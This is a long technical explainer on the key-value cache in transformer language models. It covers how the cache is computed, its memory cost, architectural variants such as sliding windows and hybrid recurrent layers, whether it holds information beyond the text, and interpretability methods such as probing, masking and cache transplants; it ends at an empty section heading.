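# The key-value cache as stored state in transformer language models

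## How the key-value cache works

The key-value cache is the data that a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models, keeps about text it has already processed. Engineers built the cache because the model writes one small piece of text at a time and would otherwise have to reprocess the whole text for each new piece. The cache also matters to researchers because, in an ordinary transformer, it is the only information from the earlier text that enters the computation when the model processes a new piece. Anyone who wants to explain or change a model's behaviour over a long document can therefore look in the cache.

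### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has about 262,000 entries (Gemma Team, *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

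Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the worked example here, the vector has 2,560 numbers. It then passes through a stack of layers, 34 in this model according to Google's Gemma documentation. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so each token position carries a running total, called the residual stream, from the bottom of the stack to the top. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into the probabilities for the next token.

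Each layer has a feed-forward part and an attention part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, reading the vector there and adding its result at the same position. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, each applying the same mechanism with its own weights.

### Queries, keys and values

At each position a head multiplies the (rescaled) residual vector by three weight matrices that training has fixed. The results are three shorter vectors, 256 numbers each in Gemma 3 4B: the query, the key and the value. To update position $p$, the head compares the query at $p$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $p$, and then takes a weighted average of the values. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out the standard equations, which come to this:

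$$\text{output}_p=\sum_{j\le p}\alpha_{pj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{pj}=\frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i\le p}\exp(q_p\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_p\cdot k_j$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. It is large when the vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, stops the scores from growing with that length. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is about 0.67 times the first position's value plus 0.24 times the second's plus 0.09 times the third's. The model joins the outputs of all the heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $p$.

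A position's key determines how much weight the position gets, and its value is what the position contributes, scaled by that weight.

### Why an entry never changes

The condition $j\le p$ in the formula is the causal mask, which prevents each position from attending to later ones. The cache relies on this mask. In the first layer, a token's key and value come from its entry in the lookup table, so they depend only on that token. The first layer's attention then mixes in earlier positions, so the keys and values in the second layer and every layer above depend only on the text up to and including that token. Later tokens therefore never change a position's keys and values once the model has computed them, and the cache grows only at its end.

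Later tokens do not change entries already in the cache. In "The bank was muddy", the model writes the entry for "bank" before "muddy" arrives, so only the entries for "muddy" and later tokens can reflect a revised reading of "bank". Likewise, a document's entries can reflect a question only if the question comes before the document.

The formula also shows that earlier text can affect later text only through attention. The lookup table and the feed-forward part process each position separately, and position $j$ contributes only $k_j$ and $v_j$ to the attention sum at later positions. Loos and Eberle (2026) rely on this in *KV-Cache Patching*, where they copy one model's cache into another to see which behaviours transfer. The effect can also be indirect. The second token of a text can affect the cache entry of the fourth, which the ninth can then read, so blocking attention from the ninth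 token to the second does not block this indirect path.

The model computes keys and values from the residual stream with fixed matrices, so one can fairly ask whether the cache contains any information that isn't already in the text. The answer doesn't affect how the cache works.

### Prefill and decoding on five tokens

If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token, the model processes all five positions in one pass during the first phase, called prefill. At layer 1 it computes queries, keys and values for all five, applies the attention formula and the feed-forward part, and adds the results to the five residual streams. It does the same at each later layer, up to layer 34.

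The software keeps the keys and values from every layer and discards the queries, attention weights and residual vectors. The last layer also produces five output vectors, one per position, each of which could be used to predict the next token. The first four would predict tokens already in the prompt, so only the fifth is needed, and it gives a new token such as "Paris".

Decoding now begins, and the model processes one token per pass, starting with "Paris", the sixth token. At layer 1 the model computes the token's query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with six keys, five from the prompt and the token's own. The other 33 layers do the same with their own stored entries. The model uses the output vector at position six to predict the seventh token, perhaps a full stop. That new token has no cache entry until the next pass, when the model processes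 it in the same way.

The model predicted "Paris" from the output vector at "is", which the cache does not hold. So when Loos and Eberle copied the cache entries for a whole prompt, they had to run both models on the last prompt token, one to supply its entry and the other to choose the first word of the answer.

For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a model without a cache would process about 5 million token positions, while a model with one processes about 10,500. In TransformerLens, a library for research on the insides of models, the cache is an object defined in the *transformer_lens.cache.key_value_cache module*. It holds one block of keys and one block of values per layer, and has a method that appends each new token's key and value. Users can also freeze the cache to run many continuations from the same opening, which works only because later text never alters earlier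 entries.

### How large one token's entries are

Gemma 3 4B has eight query heads in each layer but only four key-value heads, for a reason that comes up below. Each key-value head stores one key and one value of 256 numbers per token, and each number takes 2 bytes. For one token over all layers that gives

$$2\times 34\times 4\times 256\times 2 = 139{,}264\ \text{bytes},$$

or 136 KB, where the leading 2 counts the key and the value. The residual vector of the same token at any one layer takes 5 KB. The five-token prompt above therefore leaves 680 KB behind. At 32,768 tokens, a cache that kept everything would fill 4.25 GB, and this limits how many long conversations one graphics processor can serve at a time. Much of recent model design is an effort to shrink that figure.

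### Position: rotary encoding

Nothing in the attention formula depends on the order of the earlier tokens, so the model needs another way to mark position. Most of the open models in this literature use rotary position encoding, which treats each query and key as a series of number pairs. Each pair is a point on a plane, and the encoding rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends on position only through the difference between their angles, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are. Values are not rotated. A stored key is therefore tied to the position where the model wrote it, and moving an entry from position 40 to position 90 requires rotating its key by a further 50 positions' worth, while its value can stay the same. (A value may still reflect position indirectly,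 since the residual stream it comes from has usually passed through attention already.) Some recent models rotate only part of the key. Qwen3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, rotates 64 of 256 numbers (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond K/V Caches*).

### Fewer and shorter entries

The simplest way to shrink the cache is grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. Gemma 3 4B has eight query heads and four key-value heads, so each pair of query heads shares one key-value head. If each query head had its own, the entries would take 272 KB per token. Grootendorst explains that in the Gemma 4 layers that attend to the whole text, eight query heads share one key-value head, and the keys are twice as long to compensate. Some models also share entries between layers. Raschka notes in *kv sharing* that only the layers that produce keys and values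 then add to the cache.

Some layers of the larger Gemma 4 models compute keys and values from the same projection. In the layers of the 31-billion-parameter model that attend to the whole text, the value is a normalised copy of the key projection, and the key is that value multiplied by a fixed set of weights, with rotary encoding applied to a quarter of its numbers. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, shows that the cache therefore needs only 640 numbers per head and token, whereas serving software stores 1,024. Because that software usually stores keys and values separately, an experimenter can change one without the other, but this creates a pair that the model would never produce by itself.

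Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, stores one short vector per token and layer and expands it into keys and values on demand. Qasim and colleagues report that this reduces storage by 93.3%. Because position gives each token its own rotation, the model also stores a small rotated part alongside the shared vector. Changing the shared vector changes both the key and the value.

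### Entries that expire

Sliding-window attention limits how far back a layer can attend. In Gemma 3 4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, while layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 attend to all of them. Once a token falls out of the window, the software can delete its entries in the 29 layers, which reduces the token's storage from 136 KB to 20 KB. At 32,768 tokens, the whole cache then takes about 0.74 GB instead of 4.25 GB. The Gemma Team measured the effect on a 2-billion-parameter model with 32,000 tokens of context. The cache added 60% to the model's memory when every layer attended to the whole text, and less than 15% when some layers were limited to windows of 1,024 tokens.

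In such a model, a new token can attend directly to text outside the window only in the five global layers. Information from that text can also reach it indirectly, when a token inside the window takes it in at one layer and a later token attends to that token at a higher layer. An experiment on the cache entries of distant text in Gemma 3 is therefore in effect an experiment on those five layers.

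### Hybrids with a recurrent state

Qwen3.5 departs further from the basic scheme. Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version describes eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer is a form of linear attention: it computes queries, keys and values, but it does not store them token by token. It folds them into matrices of fixed size. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gives the update for one head, in a successor model, as

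$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t\,\big(v_t-\alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t\big)^{\top}$$

The layer first multiplies the old matrix $S_{t-1}$ by a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. It then computes the value that the scaled matrix returns for the new key, subtracts this from the new value, and stores the difference under the new key with strength $\beta_t$. A new key that resembles an old one therefore overwrites what was stored under the old one, so the state is no longer append-only. To read from the matrix, the layer multiplies it by the query.

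According to Cai and colleagues, the model keeps three kinds of state: the key-value cache of its attention layers, the recurrent matrices, and the features of the last four tokens, from which the recurrent layers compute their keys and values. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the cache grows by 32 KB per token. The matrices take about 25 MB regardless of text length if stored at 2 bytes per number, so they are larger than the cache until the text reaches roughly 770 tokens.

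No part of a recurrent matrix belongs to a single token. *TokenGate* (2026), which speeds up models by dropping unimportant tokens, prunes the cache of Qwen3.5's attention layers but cannot prune the recurrent state token by token. Cai and colleagues point out that cutting the cache back to an earlier length does not recover the earlier matrix either. They also tested how a disturbance spreads. In the 9-billion-parameter model, they set only the short feature history to zero, let the model process four more tokens, and then restored one kind of state to its proper value. Restoring the feature history left the model's predictions about ten times further from normal than restoring the recurrent matrices did, because the disturbance had moved into the matrices by then.

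The two stores also do different jobs, at least in small models. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, another hybrid, by having each model process a context and then answer a question with only the cache or only the recurrent state. With the cache alone, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up an item in a small dictionary or list; with the recurrent state alone, they scored zero. When the context included an instruction to answer in a certain language, the recurrent state preserved 70 to 80% of the models' compliance and the cache about 1%, even though a model with only the cache could still name the language when asked.

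Wiping one store creates a condition that doesn't occur in normal use, which could explain part of the collapse. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the intact cache from one context with the intact recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its fact from the context that supplied the cache and its language from the context that supplied the recurrent state. The tasks were small and synthetic, but the effect is large enough that it is risky to treat results on Qwen3.5 as results about the key-value cache. When Loos and Eberle copy the "cache" of Qwen3.5-4B from one model to another, most of what they copy is recurrent state.

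## Whether the cache holds anything the text does not

The state of a system is whatever its future behaviour still depends on once the past is fixed. Two different pasts that leave the same state lead to the same future, given the same inputs from then on. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) puts a language model in this form:

$$(h_t, o_t) = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

$x_t$ is the new token, $h_t$ is the cache after that token, and $o_t$ is the output vector from which the model predicts the next token. Earlier tokens affect $o_t$ only through $h_{t-1}$, so the cache is a state.

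The text can also serve as the stored state, since a program could keep only the list of token numbers, run the model over the whole list for each new token, and get the same output more slowly. A token number from Gemma 3's vocabulary fits in 18 bits, while the 4-billion-parameter model's cache entries for that token take 136 KB, about 62,000 times as much. Najafi Zadeh (2026), in *Understanding and Optimizing KV-cache Management for Long-Context LLM Inference*, puts the cache for 128,000 tokens in Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 70B at roughly 30 GB. The token numbers would fit in half a megabyte.

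### The argument that the cache is only saved work

The case for calling the cache redundant has three premises:

1. At each layer, the model computes a position's key and value from the residual vector entering that layer, by fixed steps.
2. That residual vector depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to that position, because every lower layer is a fixed calculation too.
3. The weights are the same whenever the model runs.

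Anyone with the text and the weights can therefore compute the cache. By the data processing inequality, computing one thing from another cannot add information about anything else. If $T$ is the text, $C$ the cache and $Y$ anything to be predicted, then $I(C;Y)\le I(T;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another.

The cache doesn't lose any of the text either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts lead to different hidden states, found no two texts with the same hidden state in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the proof holds only "almost surely", meaning for all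 but a vanishing share of possible weights, and that it treats the model's numbers as real numbers, although computers store them with finite precision. The theorem is hardly needed for a full cache, because a token's key and value in the first layer depend only on the token. Comparing them with those of all 262,000 vocabulary entries would identify the token, unless two entries happened to match.

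### Exact reconstruction in six models

Qasim and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that the cache is entirely redundant. They tested six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. For a 24-token prompt, they recorded the residual vectors entering each layer and recomputed the keys and values from them. The results matched the cache exactly in the five models whose layers all attend to the whole text, and in the five global layers of Gemma 3 4B.

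In Gemma's 29 sliding-window layers, the values matched but the keys did not. Qasim and colleagues attribute this to the software counting positions from the start of the window. That explanation is odd because the 24-token prompt fits easily in the 1,024-token window. Gemma 3 rotates keys at a different rate in these layers than in its global ones, and using the global rate everywhere would produce the same pattern. When the researchers ran their cache-free procedure on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. The drop looks like a fault in the reconstruction, because in another test Gemma generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache.

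They also tested what they call a Markov property, meaning that the layers above a given layer need only the residual stream at that layer. They ran SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replaced the residual vectors of the French run with those of the Australian run at one layer. The model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities of the Australian run, whichever of the 30 layers they chose. But if the replacement covers every position, this result is guaranteed, because the remaining layers do the same computation on the same numbers. The test therefore shows that the software works but provides little evidence about the model.

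Exact equality also depends on rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A model that processes a text in one pass adds in a different order from one that extends a cache token by token. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared the two procedures in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, using three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two procedures always chose the same tokens. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in serving, all 31,500 pairs of generated texts differed somewhere.

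The size of the 16-bit effect is unclear. In their main experiment, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) averaged more than 10, but in a follow-up it was about 0.11, with a flip rate of about 1%. Rounding is unlikely to produce a divergence of 10, but one could easily arise if the comparison continued after the two texts began to differ, because the model would then be continuing different texts. The models also solved only 1 to 7% of the maths problems in the test, so the accuracy gaps between the two procedures mean little. Qasim and colleagues saw no flips in 16-bit arithmetic, but six runs of 30 tokens are too few to rule out a rate near 1%.

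The number of requests a server handles together can change the order of the additions, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, so two caches for the same text can differ slightly. The difference comes from how the hardware did the sums, so the argument that the cache is redundant still holds.

### Whether one vector per token is enough

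Qasim and colleagues also propose saving one residual vector per token instead of its keys and values, which would be recomputed on demand. In Gemma 3 4B, this would reduce storage per token from 136 KB to 5 KB. These figures compare a vector from one layer with keys and values from 34 layers.

A new token starts at layer 1 and needs the cached keys and values of every layer. Suppose the software saves only the vector entering layer 20 at each position. One matrix multiplication each gives the key and value for layer 20. The entries for layers 21 to 34 depend on what layer 20 and later layers add, including information their attention reads from earlier positions, so the software has to run those layers again over all the positions. The entries for layers 1 to 19 are harder to recover, because the saved vector is a running total and no fixed matrix separates it into its earlier stages.

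Saving the vector that enters layer 1 would avoid the problem with the lower layers, but that vector is the token's row in the lookup table. The 18-bit token ID already determines its 5 KB of data, and the model would have to compute everything else again from the start.

The remaining option is to save one vector per layer, which takes

$$34\times 5{,}120 = 174{,}080\ \text{bytes}$$

per token, a quarter more than the 139,264 bytes of keys and values. Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *XQuant*, built a system on this option and ran into the same arithmetic. In Llama 2 7B, where every query head has its own key and value, the input vector of a layer is half the size of that layer's entries, so saving it halves the memory. In Llama 3.1 8B, where four query heads share each key and value, the input vector has 4,096 numbers and the key and value together have 2,048. Saving the input there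 doubles the memory, so for such models they save a shortened version that is as large as the keys and values but survives coarser rounding. They also found that the input vectors of neighbouring layers are very similar, and cut memory tenfold in Llama 2 7B by storing small corrections from layer to layer, with almost no loss in prediction quality. This is the nearest thing to one vector serving all layers, and it still needs a correction for each layer.

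The details in Qasim and colleagues' paper fit this reading. Their memory formula counts one saved vector shared by all layers, while their compute formula counts two matrix multiplications at a single layer. They report that rebuilding the entries of 500 tokens can take a fifth to a third of the time needed to read them from memory, but this assumes the right vector for the layer is already available. They write in the limitations that their prototype used full recomputation. That would explain why its output matched the full cache at every memory limit, while five methods that delete entries, and so can't rebuild them, matched on at most 28% of tokens. The experiments support the claim that the text determines the cache, but they don't show that a few matrix multiplications are enough for a 27-fold saving. A system that recomputes everything could store the token numbers instead of the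 vectors.

### Usable information

Two things can contain the same information and still differ greatly in how easy they are to use. An encrypted message determines the original, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) turns this into a measure. One first fixes a family of permitted readers. Each reader is a function that takes $X$, or an empty input, and returns probabilities for $Y$. The usable information that $X$ holds about $Y$ is then

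$$U = S_{\text{empty}} - S_X$$

where $S_X$ is the average surprise of the best reader in the family when it sees $X$, and $S_{\text{empty}}$ is the same for the empty input. Surprise is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

Suppose a yes-or-no question about a long report has two equally likely answers. If no permitted reader can work out the answer from the raw text, the best one assigns each answer a probability of 50%. Its surprise is 1 bit with or without the text, so the text holds 0 usable bits. If a reader from the same family assigns the right answer a probability of 90% when given the cache, its surprise falls to 0.15 bits, so the cache holds 0.85 usable bits. An unlimited reader would get the full bit from either the text or the cache.

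This doesn't break the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing adds no information and can only make existing information easier to use, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives decryption as the simple case. If the family contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and *Conditional probing* (2021) adds that two representations that determine each other are then equally useful. The text and the cache determine each other, so the redundancy argument is correct for a reader that can compute any function.

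During generation, the model does far less computation for each new token than it did to process the prompt. For a 10,000-token prompt, prefill runs 34 layers at 10,000 positions, while processing a new token runs them at one. In each layer, the eight attention heads at that position retrieve eight weighted averages of 256 numbers each, however long the text is. Depth also limits what one position can compute. If the model needed 20 layers at an earlier position to combine two facts, a later token can retrieve the result at layer 21. Without that stored result, the model would have to find both facts, combine them and use the result within the 34 layers at the new position. A model running without a cache avoids this limit by repeating the work at every earlier position, so it can extract far more from the text than the new position could alone.

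In practice, the model reading the text may be able to predict only part of the cache. Finn, in *Speculative KV coding*, compresses a large model's cache by using a model that needs less compute to predict the entries from the same prompt. Running the large model itself on the text would reproduce the cache, apart from rounding differences, so none of it would need to be stored. The other model's predictions shrink the lossless file by a factor of up to about four, and the rest has to be stored.

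### When the text no longer determines the cache

The redundancy argument depends on the cache having been computed from the visible text in the ordinary way, with the model's own weights. Several common operations break this condition. Serving software may evict entries to save memory, which leaves the model without part of a text that the user can still see. Entries written while a passage was present can also reflect that passage after its own entries are gone, as happens in the normal operation of sliding-window models.

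Cache steering adds a vector to stored keys or values, and there may be no prompt that produces the resulting cache. Loos and Eberle copy entries between a fine-tuned model and the original, so the text is the same in both runs but the copied entries were computed with different weights. A learned prefix consists of keys and values that come from training and correspond to no tokens.

Software can also save entries from one run and load them into a conversation that never contained the passage. *Byte-Exact KV-State Grafting Turns a Frozen Small Model into a Verified-Knowledge Flywheel* describes such an experiment. In a fixed deterministic set-up, a block restored at its original position gave the same output scores, byte for byte, as a fresh computation. A block moved to another position left a small difference, which the experimenters traced to rounding in the model itself.

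In all these cases, recomputing the cache from the visible text with the unmodified model restores the ordinary entries. If a behaviour then disappears, the stored entries carried something that the visible text didn't. If the behaviour persists, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may already have written text under the influence of the altered entries, and that text is now part of the input.

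### Comparison with a recurrent network

A recurrent network also updates a state with every token, but its state has a fixed size. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) describe a transformer as a recurrent network whose state can grow without limit. They limit its size by dropping cache entries, using attention to choose which tokens to drop. On four long-range tasks, this method came close to the full model's performance, in some cases with an eighth of the cache.

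A fixed-size state of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ texts, so some texts must eventually share a state. That limit can be high: the recurrent matrices of Qwen3.5-4B take about 25 MB, enough in principle for some 11 million tokens at 18 bits each. Yet when Afendulev and colleagues left the model with only its recurrent state, it scored zero at looking up an item in a small dictionary. The dictionary was well within the state's capacity, so either the update rule hadn't kept the item or the model couldn't retrieve it, which makes usable information a better guide here than capacity.

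An ordinary transformer can also go back 100 tokens by deleting their cache entries, whereas a recurrent network must restore a saved copy of its earlier state or reprocess the text from the start.

*Tensor Cache* (2026) combines ordinary cache entries with a matrix of fixed size. Each layer keeps entries for recent tokens. When an entry expires, the layer adds the outer product of its key and value (a table of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other) to the matrix. Queries read from both stores, and a learned gate mixes the results. An expired token no longer has a separate entry that could be copied or deleted.

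## How to tell what an entry stores from what the model uses

The usable information in a cache entry depends on what reads it, which can be a separate classifier or the model itself. Information is decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, can recover it. It is accessible if some prompt or intervention gets the model to answer from it. It is used if the unmodified model's output depends on it.

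### Where the three come apart

Information can be decodable from the cache without being accessible to the model. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave three models short prompts that put items in boxes and then swapped two of the boxes. They blocked attention to parts of the prompt when the question came. The models could always name a swapped box when only the swap instruction was visible, but accuracy fell to 0.41, about chance, when the instruction was blocked too. The instruction's entries were still in the cache, and a probe could have recovered the box letters from them, because a first-layer entry depends only on its own token.

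Accessible information can also go unused. With the item descriptions hidden, the same models correctly answered at most 6% of questions about the boxes' contents, whereas readers that Wu and Shomali trained on the frozen cache correctly answered 75 to 100%. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, show a similar gap without training. They collected two-step questions, such as "What is the largest city in sushi's country of origin?", where the model got each step right separately but failed when they were combined. Copying the hidden vector from the question's last token back to an earlier token corrected some answers. The dataset was small, and they call the findings "by no means conclusive".

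In other cases a probe succeeds, but the output barely depends on what it finds. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head to predict the next token in strings of nested brackets. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimate of nesting depth correlated with the true depth at 0.67, yet removing from the residual stream the directions the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random position. The model does not ignore the depth directions, though, because interventions on queries and keys showed that they help compute where attention goes.

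### Retention, accessibility and utilisation

Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, draw a similar distinction for text models. They ask whether information remains in the cache (retention), whether attention can still reach it (accessibility), and whether the model uses it while generating (utilisation). They deleted 10 to 90% of the cache entries in five Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

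Deletion can differ from head to head, so one head may keep a token that another drops. Their Global Eviction Ratio counts only the tokens that every head has dropped:

$$\text{GER}=\frac{\text{answer-relevant tokens that no head has kept}}{\text{all answer-relevant tokens}}$$

If an answer depends on four tokens and one of them is missing from every head, the ratio is 0.25. The paper also gives a simple model of why moderate deletion does little harm. If $k$ heads can each supply a token, and each keeps it independently with probability $p$, the token survives in at least one head with probability at least $1-(1-p)^k$. With eight heads, that is 99.6% when half the entries are deleted and 57% when 90% are. Heads are unlikely to drop tokens independently, so the formula is only an illustration.

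Answers stayed largely intact under moderate deletion, but the rate of made-up answers and the eviction ratio both jumped near 90% deletion. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream to predict the category of the right answer, such as person or location. Near 90% deletion, the probes could still predict some categories while the model was making answers up. Under lighter deletion, some probe scores fell while the answers stayed right, so the scores were a poor guide to whether the model would answer correctly. A high score also doesn't show that the answer survived, because the probes predict only its category. The researchers infer utilisation from the answers, without intervening on single entries.

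The argument that total eviction leaves the model guessing assumes that no surviving entry has already stored the answer. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) reports a case where one had. Llama 3.1 could often retrieve a code from the prompt just after the code's own entries had left a rolling window, though accuracy fell as the distance grew. Successful retrieval shows that the information was still accessible, but not which entries held it.

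### What probes and the logit lens can show

A high probe score means that a simple function can recover a property from a vector, but it doesn't show that the model computes anything like that function. If a linear probe scores low, the model may still store the property in a form the probe can't express.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a residual vector from a middle layer and applies the model's own last step, which turns the vector into scores for the next token. This shows which words already score highest at that layer, but it can miss information that isn't a candidate for the next word. Sharma and colleagues note that it, too, only shows that a variable is readable.

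Both tools are usually applied to the residual stream, which the cache doesn't store. In Gemma 3 4B, each layer turns a residual vector of 2,560 numbers into 1,024 numbers of keys and 1,024 of values. That layer's entry therefore loses at least 512 independent directions of the vector, and a probe on the residual stream may rely on one of them. Training the probe on the stored keys and values avoids this problem.

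Hussein and colleagues' method, Patchscopes, uses the model itself as the decoder. They copy a hidden vector into a second prompt, for example one about the largest city of a placeholder "x", and let the model finish the sentence. Patchscopes beat probes in early layers on seven of eight tasks, but probes did better in some later layers on four. A correct completion shows that the model can extract the information from the vector when processing the second prompt. Whether the model uses that information in the first prompt needs a separate test.

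### Masking and recomputation

Masking sets a position's attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The other weights grow so that they still sum to 1. With scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, masking the first position raises the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.73 and 0.27. The stored entries don't change. If the output changes, the model was probably using the masked entry directly. If it doesn't, the entry may still have had an indirect effect through later entries.

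Recomputation removes that indirect route by processing the text again without the passage. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) applies both methods to cached records that a newer record replaces. In a task about quantities, masking strengthened the preference for the new value in all eight models, but six of them lost complete answers, which measuring only the preference would have missed.

### Why zeroing misleads

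Zeroing overwrites an entry's key and value with zeros, but the position still receives attention, because a key of zeros has a score of 0 with every query and $e^0$ is 1. In the three-position example, zeroing the first entry changes the weights to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The first position takes about a fifth of the attention but adds nothing to the head's output, so the output shrinks. If the other scores were all negative, the zeroed position would get the largest weight.

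Zeroing an entry therefore removes its content and also gives the layers above a vector that ordinary text is unlikely to produce. If accuracy falls, the experiment doesn't show which change was responsible. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, labels zeroing as outside the model's normal range by construction. Adding random noise has the same weakness, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that it could even produce illusory results. The paper favours substituting entries from a comparable real text, such as one with "The Colosseum" in place of "The Eiffel Tower". Entries from neutral filler text can serve the same purpose. When Wu and Shomali overwrote a variable name's entries, they tried both zeros and the entries of a name with nothing attached to it.

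### Transplants

A transplant copies entries from a donor run into a recipient run, so every copied value comes from real text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this kind of replacement over ablation in most situations. It explains that copying from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the copied part is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the part is necessary. When two entries each hold the full answer, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, but when the model has to combine them, both are necessary and neither is sufficient.

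Researchers can copy a whole entry from a donor cache to a recipient cache, or only its values or only its keys. In the first layer changed, a value-only transplant doesn't affect the attention weights, so a position with a weight of 0.67 contributes the donor's value at that same weight. A key-only transplant changes the weight, but the position still contributes the recipient's value. If the answer follows the donor after one of these partial transplants, the difference was in the part that was copied. Changes in one layer also alter the queries in later layers, so transplants across many layers separate the effects of keys and values less cleanly. Partial transplants also pair keys with values from a different cache.

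A transplanted entry carries everything its position gathered from the donor's text, which can make the position look more capable than it is. Mao, Mackey and Lin (*Contiguity, Not Importance*, 2026) edited one record in contexts of about 5,000 tokens and asked questions whose answers depended on the edit through unchanged later text. They ranked the later positions by the effect of transplanting them. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, copying the top eight from a clean run recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the gap between the outdated cache and a clean one. Recomputing the same eight inside the outdated cache recovered 0.21 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 in the other two, because the recomputed positions had to attend to outdated neighbours. A transplant can therefore show where clean information would affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the position could rebuild that information.

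### Ablating heads

Researchers can also remove or replace the output of whole attention heads to see whether an answer passes through them. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) studied prompts in which a rule and a field, such as an order's status, determine the right action. Twelve late heads accounted for 0.78 of the effect on the decision, while twelve random heads accounted for about none.

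Each head attends to many positions, so this result alone doesn't identify the entry that matters. Blocking one head's attention to a single position does identify it, as when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to the matching bracket. A null result is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use an entry, since another head may supply the same information.

### Measuring recovery

Most of the numbers in this literature come from one formula:

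$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{unpatched}}}{m_{\text{target}}-m_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for two answers, for example the new answer minus the old one. Mao and colleagues score each answer by its average log probability per token. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the clean run.

Suppose the unpatched model scores −4, the target run scores +6, and copying one entry moves the score to −3.8. Then

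$$R=\frac{-3.8-(-4)}{6-(-4)}=\frac{0.2}{10}=0.02$$

The patch has closed 2% of the gap, and the model still strongly prefers the old answer. The preference would switch at a score of 0, a recovery of 0.4. On a prompt whose score runs from −9 to +1, it would take a recovery of 0.9. The generated answers therefore need checking too. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing the positions that the question attended to most recovered 0.53 of the gap on average, but the new answer appeared by itself in only one of 34 cases.

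Score gaps measure an effect better than probabilities do. In the example, a shift of 0.2 in the score gap raises the new answer's share of the two answers' combined probability from 1.8% to 2.2%. Starting from a tie, the same shift would raise it from 50% to 55%. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that most effects add up on the scale of raw scores, while probabilities exaggerate those near a threshold. The score gap also stays the same when something raises both scores equally.

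Mao and colleagues don't limit the recovery ratio to between 0 and 1, so readers can see when a patch overshoots the target or moves the score in the wrong direction. They exclude prompts whose unpatched and target scores are equal, because the formula would divide by zero. Very small gaps between these scores are also a problem. If the unpatched score is −0.1, the target +0.1 and the patched score +0.3, the recovery is 2.0, and a few such prompts can distort an average.

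### The controls a transplant needs

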